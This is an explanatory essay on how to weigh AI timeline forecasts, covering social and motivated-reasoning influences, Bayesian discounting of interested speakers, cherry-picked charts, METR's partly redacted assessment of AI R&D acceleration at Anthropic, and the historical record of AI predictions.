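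Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that unprimed readers get such questions right 90 per cent of the time and primed readers 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. If you have an even chance of being in either group, you should expect to be right

(0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 50%) = 70% of the time.

So you should become less confident that pet therapy works, but you don't have to give up the belief. If the chance that you were primed were 70 per cent, the figure would fall to 62 per cent, and if it were 30 per cent, the figure would be 78 per cent. How much confidence you should lose depends on how likely the influence is and how much harm it does, and you can estimate both without looking at the data on pets again.

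### What the check may use

The researcher in San Francisco need not ignore everything about how she reached her forecast, as Christensen (2018) explains in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*. He imagines a hospital doctor who works out a drug dose after 27 hours without sleep. The doctor cannot dismiss the worry about tiredness by saying that the patient's chart supports exactly this dose, because his tiredness is a reason to doubt his reading of the chart. But he can use facts about his reasoning, as long as he does not assume that the reasoning is correct.

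In another of Christensen's examples, you do an easy sum several times with pencil and calculator and get 17. A friend who seems to have been just as careful says the answer is 13. You can stay confident, because two people who check an easy sum this carefully almost never get different answers. Your friend is probably joking or muddled, and you know you are neither. You could have reasoned this way before you saw the sum, which is a useful test of whether a check is independent.

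That someone rechecked their reasoning is also a fact about how they reasoned, and rechecking often makes a correct answer more likely. But this gives little support to White's advice to reassess the arguments when the worry is bias. Rechecking works against slips because they are unlikely to happen the same way twice, whereas a bias will probably affect the second reading as it did the first. Worsnip makes this objection to White, arguing that if someone's wishes distorted their first look at the evidence, they can distort the next one as well.

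A stricter principle would require you to have an independent reason to think that you are *not* mistaken. White suspects that this leads to general scepticism, because nobody can show that all of her reasoning is reliable without using some of it. Vavova agrees that the requirement is too strong. Her own principle requires you to revise a belief only when there is positive reason to suspect an error, so the researcher can hold a forecast without first proving that she is reliable.

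Cohen had such a reason. He thought Harvard would have trained him as well as Oxford did, and his studies had not changed his mind about that. Yet graduates of the two universities came to opposite conclusions, so at least one university was misleading its students, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He would have had one in a case Vavova invents, where the leading opponent of the distinction at Harvard, W. V. Quine, was a spellbinding teacher and Oxford's A. J. Ayer was a bore. Harvard students would then have been more likely to follow Quine whatever the merits of his arguments.

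Vavova accepts that her principle does not require someone to revise a belief if everything else they believe rests on it, because setting it aside would leave them nothing to judge by. Such cases must be rare, though the exception seems to favour people who have built their whole outlook around one idea. Even someone who has planned their career, savings and friendships around the arrival of transformative AI still knows things about how groups influence their members that do not depend on when AI will arrive.

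### When the evidence allows several answers

Palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems harsh to call most of them irrational. *Permissivism* is the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. Schoenfield (2014) argues in *Permission to Believe* that in such cases people need not worry much about irrelevant influences on their beliefs.

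Schoenfield distinguishes worrying that a belief is irrational from worrying that it is false. If you may have taken a drug that ruins your logic, you have reason to worry about both. Another case is a woman who believes in God because of the community she grew up in, and who would have become an atheist elsewhere on the same evidence. Schoenfield assumes that this evidence permits both views, and that each community would have given the woman rational standards for weighing it. On these assumptions, she would have been rational in either community, so she has reason to worry only that her belief is false.

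To show that this second worry is not enough, Schoenfield imagines a perfectly rational man who sits alone in a cave, considers the arguments, and concludes that God exists. He knows he could rationally have concluded the opposite. No community has influenced him, but if he sets his reasoning aside, he has no grounds for expecting his conclusion to be true. A rule that treated the lack of such grounds as a reason to give up a belief would require him to give up his, and would do the same in every permissive case. Permissivists must therefore reject the rule.

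She admits that her view seems to give odd advice. On her view, you should refuse a pill that would replace your standards of reasoning with different but equally rational ones, because you now think your own standards are more likely to lead to the truth. But if you discover that you took the pill long ago, you need not worry.

Vavova answers that even if several standards are rational, a person can fail to follow her own, and an irrelevant influence can be evidence of that failure. For example, someone who cares about consistency may still accept inconsistent beliefs out of wishful thinking. Schoenfield allows for this in Cohen's case. Childhood beliefs help form a person's standards and so tend to fit them, but Cohen formed his belief as an adult, when it could easily have conflicted with standards he already had.

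Most people who hold views about AI timelines also formed them as adults. Suppose that before she moved, our researcher never trusted an economic forecast that extended a trend more than a year or two. If she now trusts a five-year extension of AI trends, she may have a good reason for treating AI differently, or she may have relaxed her standards to agree with her friends, and she can't use permissivism to determine which.

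It is also unclear how wide a range of estimates the evidence about AI permits. Reasonable people might put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20 or 50 per cent, depending on whether they give more weight to how slowly past technologies spread or to measured trends. It doesn't follow that 2 per cent and 98 per cent are equally reasonable. A group could push its members beyond the permitted range in either direction.

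Silva (2016), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues that both White and Schoenfield concede too little. In his example, a religious believer learns that he would have rejected the arguments he now accepts if he had grown up elsewhere, and becomes slightly less confident. Nearly everyone would call that response reasonable. White could say that the man is blameless but has misjudged what matters. Silva argues that we cannot explain why the response is reasonable unless the man's belief has lost some justification.

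### Suspiciously convenient beliefs

The influences on Cohen and the primed reader had nothing to do with what they wanted to be true. Worsnip discusses beliefs that suit the believer. One of his examples is a billionaire who concludes that income tax is theft. Another is a socialist politician, close to the trade unions, who believes that the protectionist policies the unions want also help the poorest people abroad. This belief spares him a painful choice between the unions and the foreign poor. Both men are sincere and have sophisticated arguments that they think should persuade anyone.

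Even so, Worsnip argues that they should become less confident:

1. If a belief is suspiciously convenient, that is some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it.
2. Evidence of motivated reasoning is some evidence that the belief is irrational.
3. Someone who gets evidence that her belief is irrational should become less confident in it.
4. So someone whose belief is suspiciously convenient should become less confident in it.

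Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish to believe something influences how she handles the evidence. She may look for support and avoid objections, give too much weight to whatever helps her case, or count a fact as support when it isn't. Because she is still considering evidence, she feels objective. Psychologists have found such reasoning among people of all political views and levels of education, and people are quicker to notice it in others than in themselves.

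The priming experiment shows why a convenient conclusion is itself a warning sign. Suppose the experimenters test many claims, half of them true, and prime 100 of 200 readers to accept the claim they are given. All 100 primed readers accept their claim, and 50 of them are right. The 100 unprimed readers are right 90 per cent of the time, so about 50 accept their claim, and 45 of those 50 are right. In total, 150 readers accept their claim and 95 of them, about 63 per cent, are right. The 50 readers who reject their claim are all unprimed, and 45 of them, or 90 per cent, are right. A reader who knows which answer the priming favoured should therefore trust her conclusion less if it agrees with the priming, and need not worry about the priming if it doesn't.

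The second premise has exceptions. Someone may collect one-sided evidence and then reason correctly from it, and philosophers dispute whether that is irrational. Our researcher could be in this position if her friends send her every impressive result and no disappointing ones. But she still has reason to doubt her forecast, because she knows her sample is skewed.

Most of the controversy is over the third premise. Its opponents hold that the billionaire should keep his belief if and only if the arguments and evidence support it, however convenient it is. The philosopher Eyal Tal defends this with a dilemma. If the belief is rational, evidence that it is irrational is misleading. If the belief is irrational, the billionaire should already have given it up, so the evidence is superfluous. He knows that the evidence must be either misleading or superfluous, so he should ignore it.

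Worsnip replies that evidence a perfect reasoner doesn't need can still be useful to someone who has made a mistake without noticing. A perfect reasoner always sees what the evidence supports, so he has no use for signs of bias. The billionaire can't see what the evidence supports, and a sign of bias may be the only thing that alerts him to his mistake. Worsnip accuses his opponents of "ideal theory", which means working out how a perfect reasoner would behave and telling everyone else to come as close as they can. Following that advice can make an imperfect reasoner do worse, just as a sleepy driver who imitates a perfectly alert one won't pull over for the nap he needs.

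He also objects to how his opponents choose their examples. They often stipulate that the believer's arguments are good and then ask whether signs of bias should make him less confident. The stipulation makes the signs misleading, so it seems regrettable to heed them, but a real billionaire has no such assurance that his arguments are good.

Another part of his case is less secure. Worsnip observes that people who try to follow his opponents' rule will nearly always keep their convenient beliefs, because they nearly always think the evidence supports those beliefs. That makes the rule bad advice, but it could still be a correct account of which beliefs are justified. He answers that whether a rule like this is true depends partly on how well it serves our purposes, including the criticism of self-serving arguments in public debate. Few of his opponents will accept that, but his conclusion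 does not depend on it. The billionaire cannot tell from his arguments whether he is in the good case or the bad one, and what he should believe depends on the information he has.

### A forecaster among friends

Suppose our researcher now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 80 per cent. All her friends and colleagues expect it, and she enjoys being one of them. Her forecast is convenient in Worsnip's sense even if she makes no money from it, because disagreeing with them would sometimes be awkward.

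She can look for independent evidence of error in her old notes, just as a critic could look in the fundraiser's old scripts. If her forecast came forward by ten years in the first months after she moved, and no important results appeared in that time, her friends are a more likely cause of the change than the evidence. She can check this without deciding whether the forecast is correct.

She can also compare herself with people who had the same information but different friends. Suppose a company assigned new employees to teams by lot, and those who joined optimistic teams soon expected AI much earlier than those who joined sceptical ones. That would be especially strong evidence of social influence, because the employees could not have chosen teams that already shared their views. Another test is to give her several unlabelled charts and ask her to extend the lines. If she predicts faster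 growth once she knows that a chart is about AI, she should ask whether she has a reason that she could defend to a stranger. Evidence that her colleagues mock anyone who forecasts a later date is weaker, because it shows pressure to agree but not that the pressure changed her mind.

She doesn't have reason to doubt her belief just because she would have believed something else in another place. If she had grown up in a village without computers, she would have no view about AI, but the villagers know less about it than she does. Nor is it enough that groups of friends sometimes mislead each other. That is true of every group, including groups of sceptics, and shows only that she could be wrong. A critic also cannot show that her friends have misled her by pointing out how absurd their forecast is. If he has good arguments that it is absurd, he should give her those, since they are first-order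 evidence. Calling her a member of a cult doesn't turn them into independent evidence of bias.

The same restriction applies to her defence. She cannot argue that the AI trends plainly point to five years and that her friends must therefore have helped her see the truth. The number of friends who agree with her should not reassure her much either if they all persuaded one another. Agreement among twenty people who each studied the figures alone would be far better evidence than agreement among twenty who heard the same talk. But if she finds on independent grounds that her judgement is sound, she can use the trends again, and Christensen would then also let her use them to explain where the people in Boston went wrong.

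If she does find signs of bias, she has to decide how much to change her forecast. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that her reading of the evidence reflects only her friends' views. Without that reading, she would have put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20 per cent. Her new forecast should then be 50 per cent, halfway between 20 per cent and her current 80. Even if she were certain that her reading was worthless, her forecast should fall only to 20 per cent.

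The correction can also go the other way. Vavova leaves its direction open because it depends on how the influence changed the belief. A researcher in a department where everyone laughs at talk of transformative AI might have to raise her estimate when she discovers how much the laughter has affected her. If either researcher cannot work out how far her friends have swayed her, she can give the figures to competent people with no friends in either camp and see what they conclude.

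## How much should a forecast count when the speaker gains from it?

The researcher in San Francisco was correcting her own judgement, but the executive's audience has to assess someone else's, often knowing only that he made a forecast and is raising money. They can use probability theory to work out how much less weight to give the forecast because he is raising money.

### Two possible causes

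Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, analysed *explaining away* in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). In this pattern of inference, learning one cause of an event makes the event weaker evidence for another. For example, a man hears that his burglar alarm has gone off and fears a burglary. Then the radio reports a small earthquake near his house, and he knows that earthquakes sometimes set off the alarm. He becomes less worried about burglars, even though earthquakes don't keep burglars away, because the earthquake may be enough to explain the alarm.

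The executive's forecast also has two possible causes. He may predict that AI will do most research within three years because he has seen signs that it will, or because he needs money. Once the audience learns that he needs money, his forecast is weaker evidence that he has seen such signs. But the audience has no reason yet to think the forecast less likely to come true than they did before he spoke, just as the man with the alarm has no reason to think a burglary less likely than on an ordinary day.

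The pattern depends on either cause being enough by itself. A motive sometimes explains why a person speaks but not what he says. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that in early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Anthropic was filing because it wanted investors. But investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so the motive explains less of the content than it would if the company had made the claim at a conference. The threat of a lawsuit is a limited safeguard in this case, because it would be hard to prove that "may imminently" was false.

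### The engineer and the executive

Bayes' rule tells us how far to change our minds when we get new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a forecast H and a statement S:

P(H | S) / P(not-H | S) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(S | H) / P(S | not-H)

P(H | S) is the probability of H given S. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if the forecast is true than if it is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

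Suppose a listener gives the forecast a 20 per cent chance of being true, so the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A retired engineer with no stake in AI then makes the forecast. She would make it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 8. The new odds are 0.25 × 8 = 2, or a probability of 67 per cent.

Suppose the executive makes the forecast instead. He would make it with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. These are roughly the probabilities we would get if he made the forecast three times in four regardless of what he had seen, and otherwise spoke as candidly as the engineer. The likelihood ratio is about 1.19, so the new odds are about 0.30, or a probability of 23 per cent.

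A listener who mistook the executive for a disinterested expert would therefore lower her estimate from 67 to 23 per cent on learning that he is raising money. This undoes nearly all of the effect of his forecast, but leaves her slightly above the 20 per cent she started with. If she already knew he was raising money, hearing it from the critic should not change her estimate.

Many listeners don't know whether a speaker has a stake in a forecast. If a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he does, hearing the forecast should raise her confidence in it from 20 to 33 per cent. It should also raise her probability that he has a stake to 78 per cent, because people with a stake make such forecasts more often. Learning that one explanation is true then makes the other less likely. If she finds out that he has a stake, her confidence in the forecast falls to 23 per cent. If she instead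 learns from another source that the forecast is true, the probability that he has a stake falls to 54 per cent, because its truth already helps explain why he made it.

### If the executive denied it

Suppose the audience asks the executive whether AI will do most research within three years. He must answer yes or no, and he says no. The probability that he would say no is 0.05 if the forecast is true and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.25, and the listener's probability that the forecast is true falls from 20 to about 6 per cent.

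| Speaker | Answer | Probability of the answer if the forecast is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | AI will do most research | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% |
| Executive | AI will do most research | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 23% |
| Engineer | AI will not | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 5% |
| Executive | AI will not | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 6% |

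The executive's forecast is much weaker evidence than the engineer's, but his denial is about as strong as hers. He never denies the forecast when he is pitching, so a denial shows that he is speaking candidly. Courts use similar reasoning when they admit second-hand reports of statements against the speaker's interest.

If a critic would quote an executive's denial that transformative AI is coming as a damaging admission, he can't consistently say that the executive's forecast of it counts for nothing. Before the executive answers, a listener's probability that it is coming has to equal the average of the probabilities the listener would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. So if a denial would lower that probability, a forecast has to raise it, at least slightly.

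### What would push the forecast below 20 per cent?

The executive's forecast would count as evidence against itself only if he were more likely to make it when it was false than when it was true. That would make him one of Klement's anti-reliable sources, which a need for money doesn't usually do. It could do so if he made bold promises mainly when his research was going badly, because he needed new investors most then. If he made the forecast with probability 0.7 when it was true and 0.95 when it was false, hearing it should lower a listener's probability that it is true from 20 to 16 per cent. To establish that he was anti-reliable, a critic would have to show that his promises tended to precede disappointing results.

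The executive's failure to give evidence can also count against his forecast. Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn analysed a similar effect in *James Is Polite and Punctual (and Useless)* (2013). If a referee who knows a mathematics student well praises only his manners and punctuality, readers infer that the referee had nothing good to say about his mathematics. Likewise, an executive with impressive results would usually show them. Suppose the probability that he would offer only his word is 0.3 if the forecast is true and 0.6 if it is false. A listener who initially gave the forecast a 20 per cent chance of being true should then lower that to 11 per cent. The inference is weaker if the executive has another reason for silence, such as keeping the results from competitors.

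### Is it a fallacy to attack the speaker?

Logic textbooks often call an attack on the person making an argument (an *ad hominem*) a fallacy. The psychologists Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007) that the traditional fallacies are better seen as arguments whose strength varies and can be measured with Bayes' rule. On this approach, "he is raising money" is a good objection to the extent that it changes the likelihood ratio.

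In *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009), Hahn, Harris and Corner tested how people combine what someone argues with how reliable that person is. They found that reliability made more difference to strong arguments than to weak ones, as Bayes' rule predicts. For example, suppose the engineer became so careful that she would make the forecast only one time in a hundred if it were false. Her word would then raise the listener's confidence in the forecast from 20 to 95 per cent. If the executive became equally careful whenever he was being candid, his extra care would add less than one percentage point to the listener's confidence, because the listener can't tell when he is being candid.

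Harris, Anne Hsu and Jens Madsen studied an extreme ad hominem in *Because Hitler Did It!* (2012), in which someone rejects a policy because Hitler adopted it. In three experiments, people rated the argument as convincing as Bayes' rule implied, given either probabilities they had stated themselves or frequencies the experimenters supplied. So people can reason sensibly from information about a source, but the experiments don't show that the probabilities they bring from ordinary life are accurate. A listener who wrongly believes that executives always exaggerate will discount their claims too much, even when reasoning consistently from that belief. The right discount depends on how strongly money actually biases people.

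### When the speaker gives an argument

So far the executive has given only his word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, argues that a speaker's authority matters much less once the speaker gives an argument. He compares a famous geologist with a teenage delinquent, each of whom makes a surprising claim about rocks. If they only assert their claims, a listener should trust the geologist far more. If both give equally good technical arguments, and the listener understands them and checks the references, the listener should trust the geologist only slightly more.

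Yudkowsky explains this with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. The pavement is slippery 90 per cent of the time when the sprinkler is on, and otherwise dry. If we know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9 per cent. If we know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. The sprinkler *screens off* the night, because the night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Experts' opinions are similarly connected to the truth through the arguments and evidence that persuade them, so

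P(H | argument, speaker) = P(H | argument).

The formula applies to both disreputable and distinguished speakers. If the executive's whole case is on his chart, and the listener can judge the chart as well as he can, his need for money should not affect her judgment of the forecast. Yudkowsky grants that these conditions are never quite met in practice, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence and sometimes relies on intuitions that others would need decades of experience to share.

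### The steepest of five charts

The formula also fails if the speaker's interest affects which argument the listener sees. Suppose each of five independent tests of AI shows steep growth with probability 0.7 if the forecast is true and 0.3 if it is false. If the executive picks a test at random and its curve is steep, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.3, and the listener's confidence in the forecast should rise from 20 to 37 per cent.

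Now suppose he looks through all five and shows a steep curve if he finds one. He will find one with probability 0.998 if the forecast is true and 0.83 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so the listener should give the forecast a probability of 23 per cent, the same figure she would reach on his word alone. Even if every number on the chart is correct, the executive's search explains the chart away, because he would probably have found a steep curve even if the forecast were false.

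The listener should ask the executive for the other four curves. If four of the five are steep, her probability should be 76 per cent. If only his is steep, it should fall to 2 per cent, because the five curves together are strong evidence against his claim. If he can't produce the others, it would help to know that he named his test before anyone ran it, because then he couldn't have chosen it for its result. The same standard applies to a sceptic who shows only the flattest curve.

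Screening off also requires a listener who can assess each step of the argument. If she can't tell a sound extrapolation from a plausible but unsound one, a skilled speaker could have impressed her with either, so his argument gives her little more reason to believe him than his word alone. She may have to rely on others who can judge it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an outside researcher examines a claim about Anthropic's Mythos model. He roughly estimates that AI speeds up the employees' work by a factor of about 1.55, and he thinks well-informed employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. He explains what would follow from a fourfold gain and why he doubts there was one, which helps a listener more than hearing that Anthropic wants investors.

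### An evaluator inside the company

When the evidence is private, a listener can still learn from someone who has seen it. In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to internal data to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, and how much of any speedup came from AI helping with the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

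In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster.

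Readers can examine part of the case themselves. METR published an analysis of AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader who suspects METR of choosing the steepest curve can see how much the choice matters. But even this part of the case relies on private data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, and only the scores of unreleased models rule that out.

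Readers can check much less of the claim that AI caused the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence either. About six weeks earlier, she had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outsiders generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. The redactions require readers to trust METR's judgement on such a question. METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, so an honest evaluator could have misread it.

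Still, this is better than the executive's choice of chart. METR saw the evidence before Anthropic redacted it, could publish its main conclusions freely, and could say when they depended on something Anthropic had removed. Anthropic could hide METR's reasons but not change its conclusions. It did have influence at other points, because it decided to invite METR. Bot Mutiny also reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

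A reader who relies on METR's word has to consider METR's interests too. METR takes no payment from the companies, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. But it has a record of disagreeing with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote of an earlier Anthropic risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

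It is also not obvious which answer Anthropic wanted. The company was preparing to sell shares, so a critic might expect it to exaggerate its progress. In August, however, it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it called a factor above 2 plausible, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A factor of two was also the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A company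 might want investors to believe in rapid progress and regulators to believe that it is still below a threshold, so a listener can't tell whether a statement was against the speaker's interest without knowing which audience it was for.

### Should anyone have been surprised?

Mowshowitz thinks that readers who changed their minds a great deal because of METR's assessment had made a mistake earlier, since people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was accelerating. But the cases of the engineer and the executive suggest a reason to wait for METR. Listeners should change their minds only a little when they hear a claim from people who gain by it, and much more when someone with less to gain examines the data and agrees. A large change of mind in November therefore doesn't show that a listener was unreasonable in October. Mowshowitz's criticism is stronger against people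 who ignored the insiders altogether, or who discounted good public evidence because the insiders agreed with it.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who published the scenario *AI 2027*, were among those who changed their minds. In August, the member who expected the fastest progress had given a 50 per cent chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their modelling is an argument that others can examine, but their agreement with METR about the current speed is not independent confirmation, because they took that speed from METR.

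Cotra shows how one can argue from the same estimate. Progress comes from computing power for training as well as from new algorithms, so for overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she estimates roughly 10 times, though this is very uncertain. A reader who knows some economics can challenge any of these steps without asking where Cotra works, but has to take much of the support for the starting figure on trust. If AI has made overall progress only 1.3 times as fast, the same steps give a speed-up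 in labour of 2 to 3 times instead of 4 to 9, before the allowance for harder ideas.

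## Are predictors of technological revolutions chronically wrong?

The track record of past predictions can count against the executive's forecast itself, but only if predictions of technological revolution have nearly always failed. The critic needs to know how often such predictions fail, and examples such as Gates on spam and Musk on Mars don't show that, because anyone can find failures among thousands of forecasts.

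### The early optimists

AI researchers have a reputation for promising too much. Muehlhauser (2016) investigated this reputation for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy by reading histories of the field and tracing famous predictions to their sources. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would start an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" for about 1994, give or take ten years.

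Other famous examples are weaker than they look. Critics often quote Simon's statement in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs, including some manual work and face-to-face services, because machines would have less of an advantage there. He was wrong about what machines could do by 1980, but he wasn't predicting that they would replace everyone. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article has so many errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", that Muehlhauser doubts the quotation. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

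Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42 per cent, thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that did one narrow commercial job. So the history contains one period of serious overconfidence about human-level AI, and the researchers who lived through it often warned younger colleagues not to repeat it. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* also reports that predictions have been similar over the decades, apart from a few very early optimistic ones.

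### Ninety-five dates

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala tried to tally AI predictions systematically. From a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, they took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. The dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

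That conclusion was a mistake. Grace (2016) reports in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the pair had misread a column in their spreadsheet. They took it to record whether an expert had made a prediction, when it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were therefore in both groups. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities), 54 per cent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 27 per cent for other AI researchers, 47 per cent for futurists and 13 per cent for everyone else. AGI researchers were among the most optimistic, either because they knew more or because optimists had chosen that work.

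A more personal accusation is that forecasters predict AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes because they want it to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, called this the Maes-Garreau law. Pattie Maes of MIT had looked at people who publicly predicted that we would upload our minds into computers, and found that they all expected it around their own seventieth birthdays. If AI forecasters did the same, this would be an excellent debunking explanation, because their predicted dates would depend on when they were born rather than on the evidence.

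Contrary to the Maes-Garreau law, people don't seem to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these placed AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested the idea another way, using a later version of the same data. If people timed AI for their old age, older people should expect it much sooner than younger people, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero. The law might still hold for uploading, which would save people from death more directly than human-level AI, but this can't be checked against Maes's data because nobody kept it.

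The collection contains fewer independent opinions than its size suggests, which weakens all of these studies. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in it came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of the first two groups could easily have taken their dates from one another.

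### Looking ten years ahead

Perhaps the critic should count forecasts about technology in general. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for audits of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new one. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them. Many forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 forecasters predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" for the year 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Others can be scored, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which was slightly too high because the actual figure was about 370. But long-range forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so a success rate of 50 per cent could be good or bad. The audits also usually couldn't show whether the forecasters had done better than someone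 who simply extended the existing trend.

With those reservations, the audits don't support the claim that forecasts nearly always fail. Richard Albright (2002) examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half had arrived by 2000, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and judged their overall accuracy quite high. Most of these forecasts concerned particular inventions. A critic could reasonably reply that an invention is easier to predict than a transformation of the whole economy, but that critic can't then use failed predictions about spam filters to discredit the executive.

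### Failed denials

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected mistakes of the opposite kind in "Hazards of Prophecy", from his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He distinguished two ways in which experts wrongly declare things impossible. In a *failure of nerve*, they know the relevant facts but won't accept what the facts imply. At the start of the twentieth century, shortly before the Wright brothers flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces would let people fly long distances. In a *failure of imagination*, the experts reason well, but nobody has yet discovered the vital fact. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Scientists discovered nuclear fission after his death, and by 1942 a reactor was running in Chicago.

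A defender of the executive can answer Simon and Minsky with Newcomb and Rutherford, but exchanging such examples does not settle the question. Clarke chose only denials that had failed, and many others have proved right, as one sceptic's record illustrates. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply the estimated chances of ten necessary steps to get 0.4 per cent. To show that his judgement deserves attention, Allyn-Feuer mentions that in 2013 he rejected the original technical design for the Hyperloop, a proposed high-speed train in a vacuum tube, and that in 2016 he said self-driving cars would not be close to commercial use by 2021. He was right both times, but he picked these examples himself and acknowledges that other predictions of his turned out less well.

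People who took AI seriously early benefit from the same kind of selection. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls acquaintances who staked their careers on AI about a decade ago. He thought this was a bad bet at the time, but they are now among the most influential people in the field. Their success is evidence that he underrated them, but people who staked their careers on a technology that failed are much less likely to appear in such an article.

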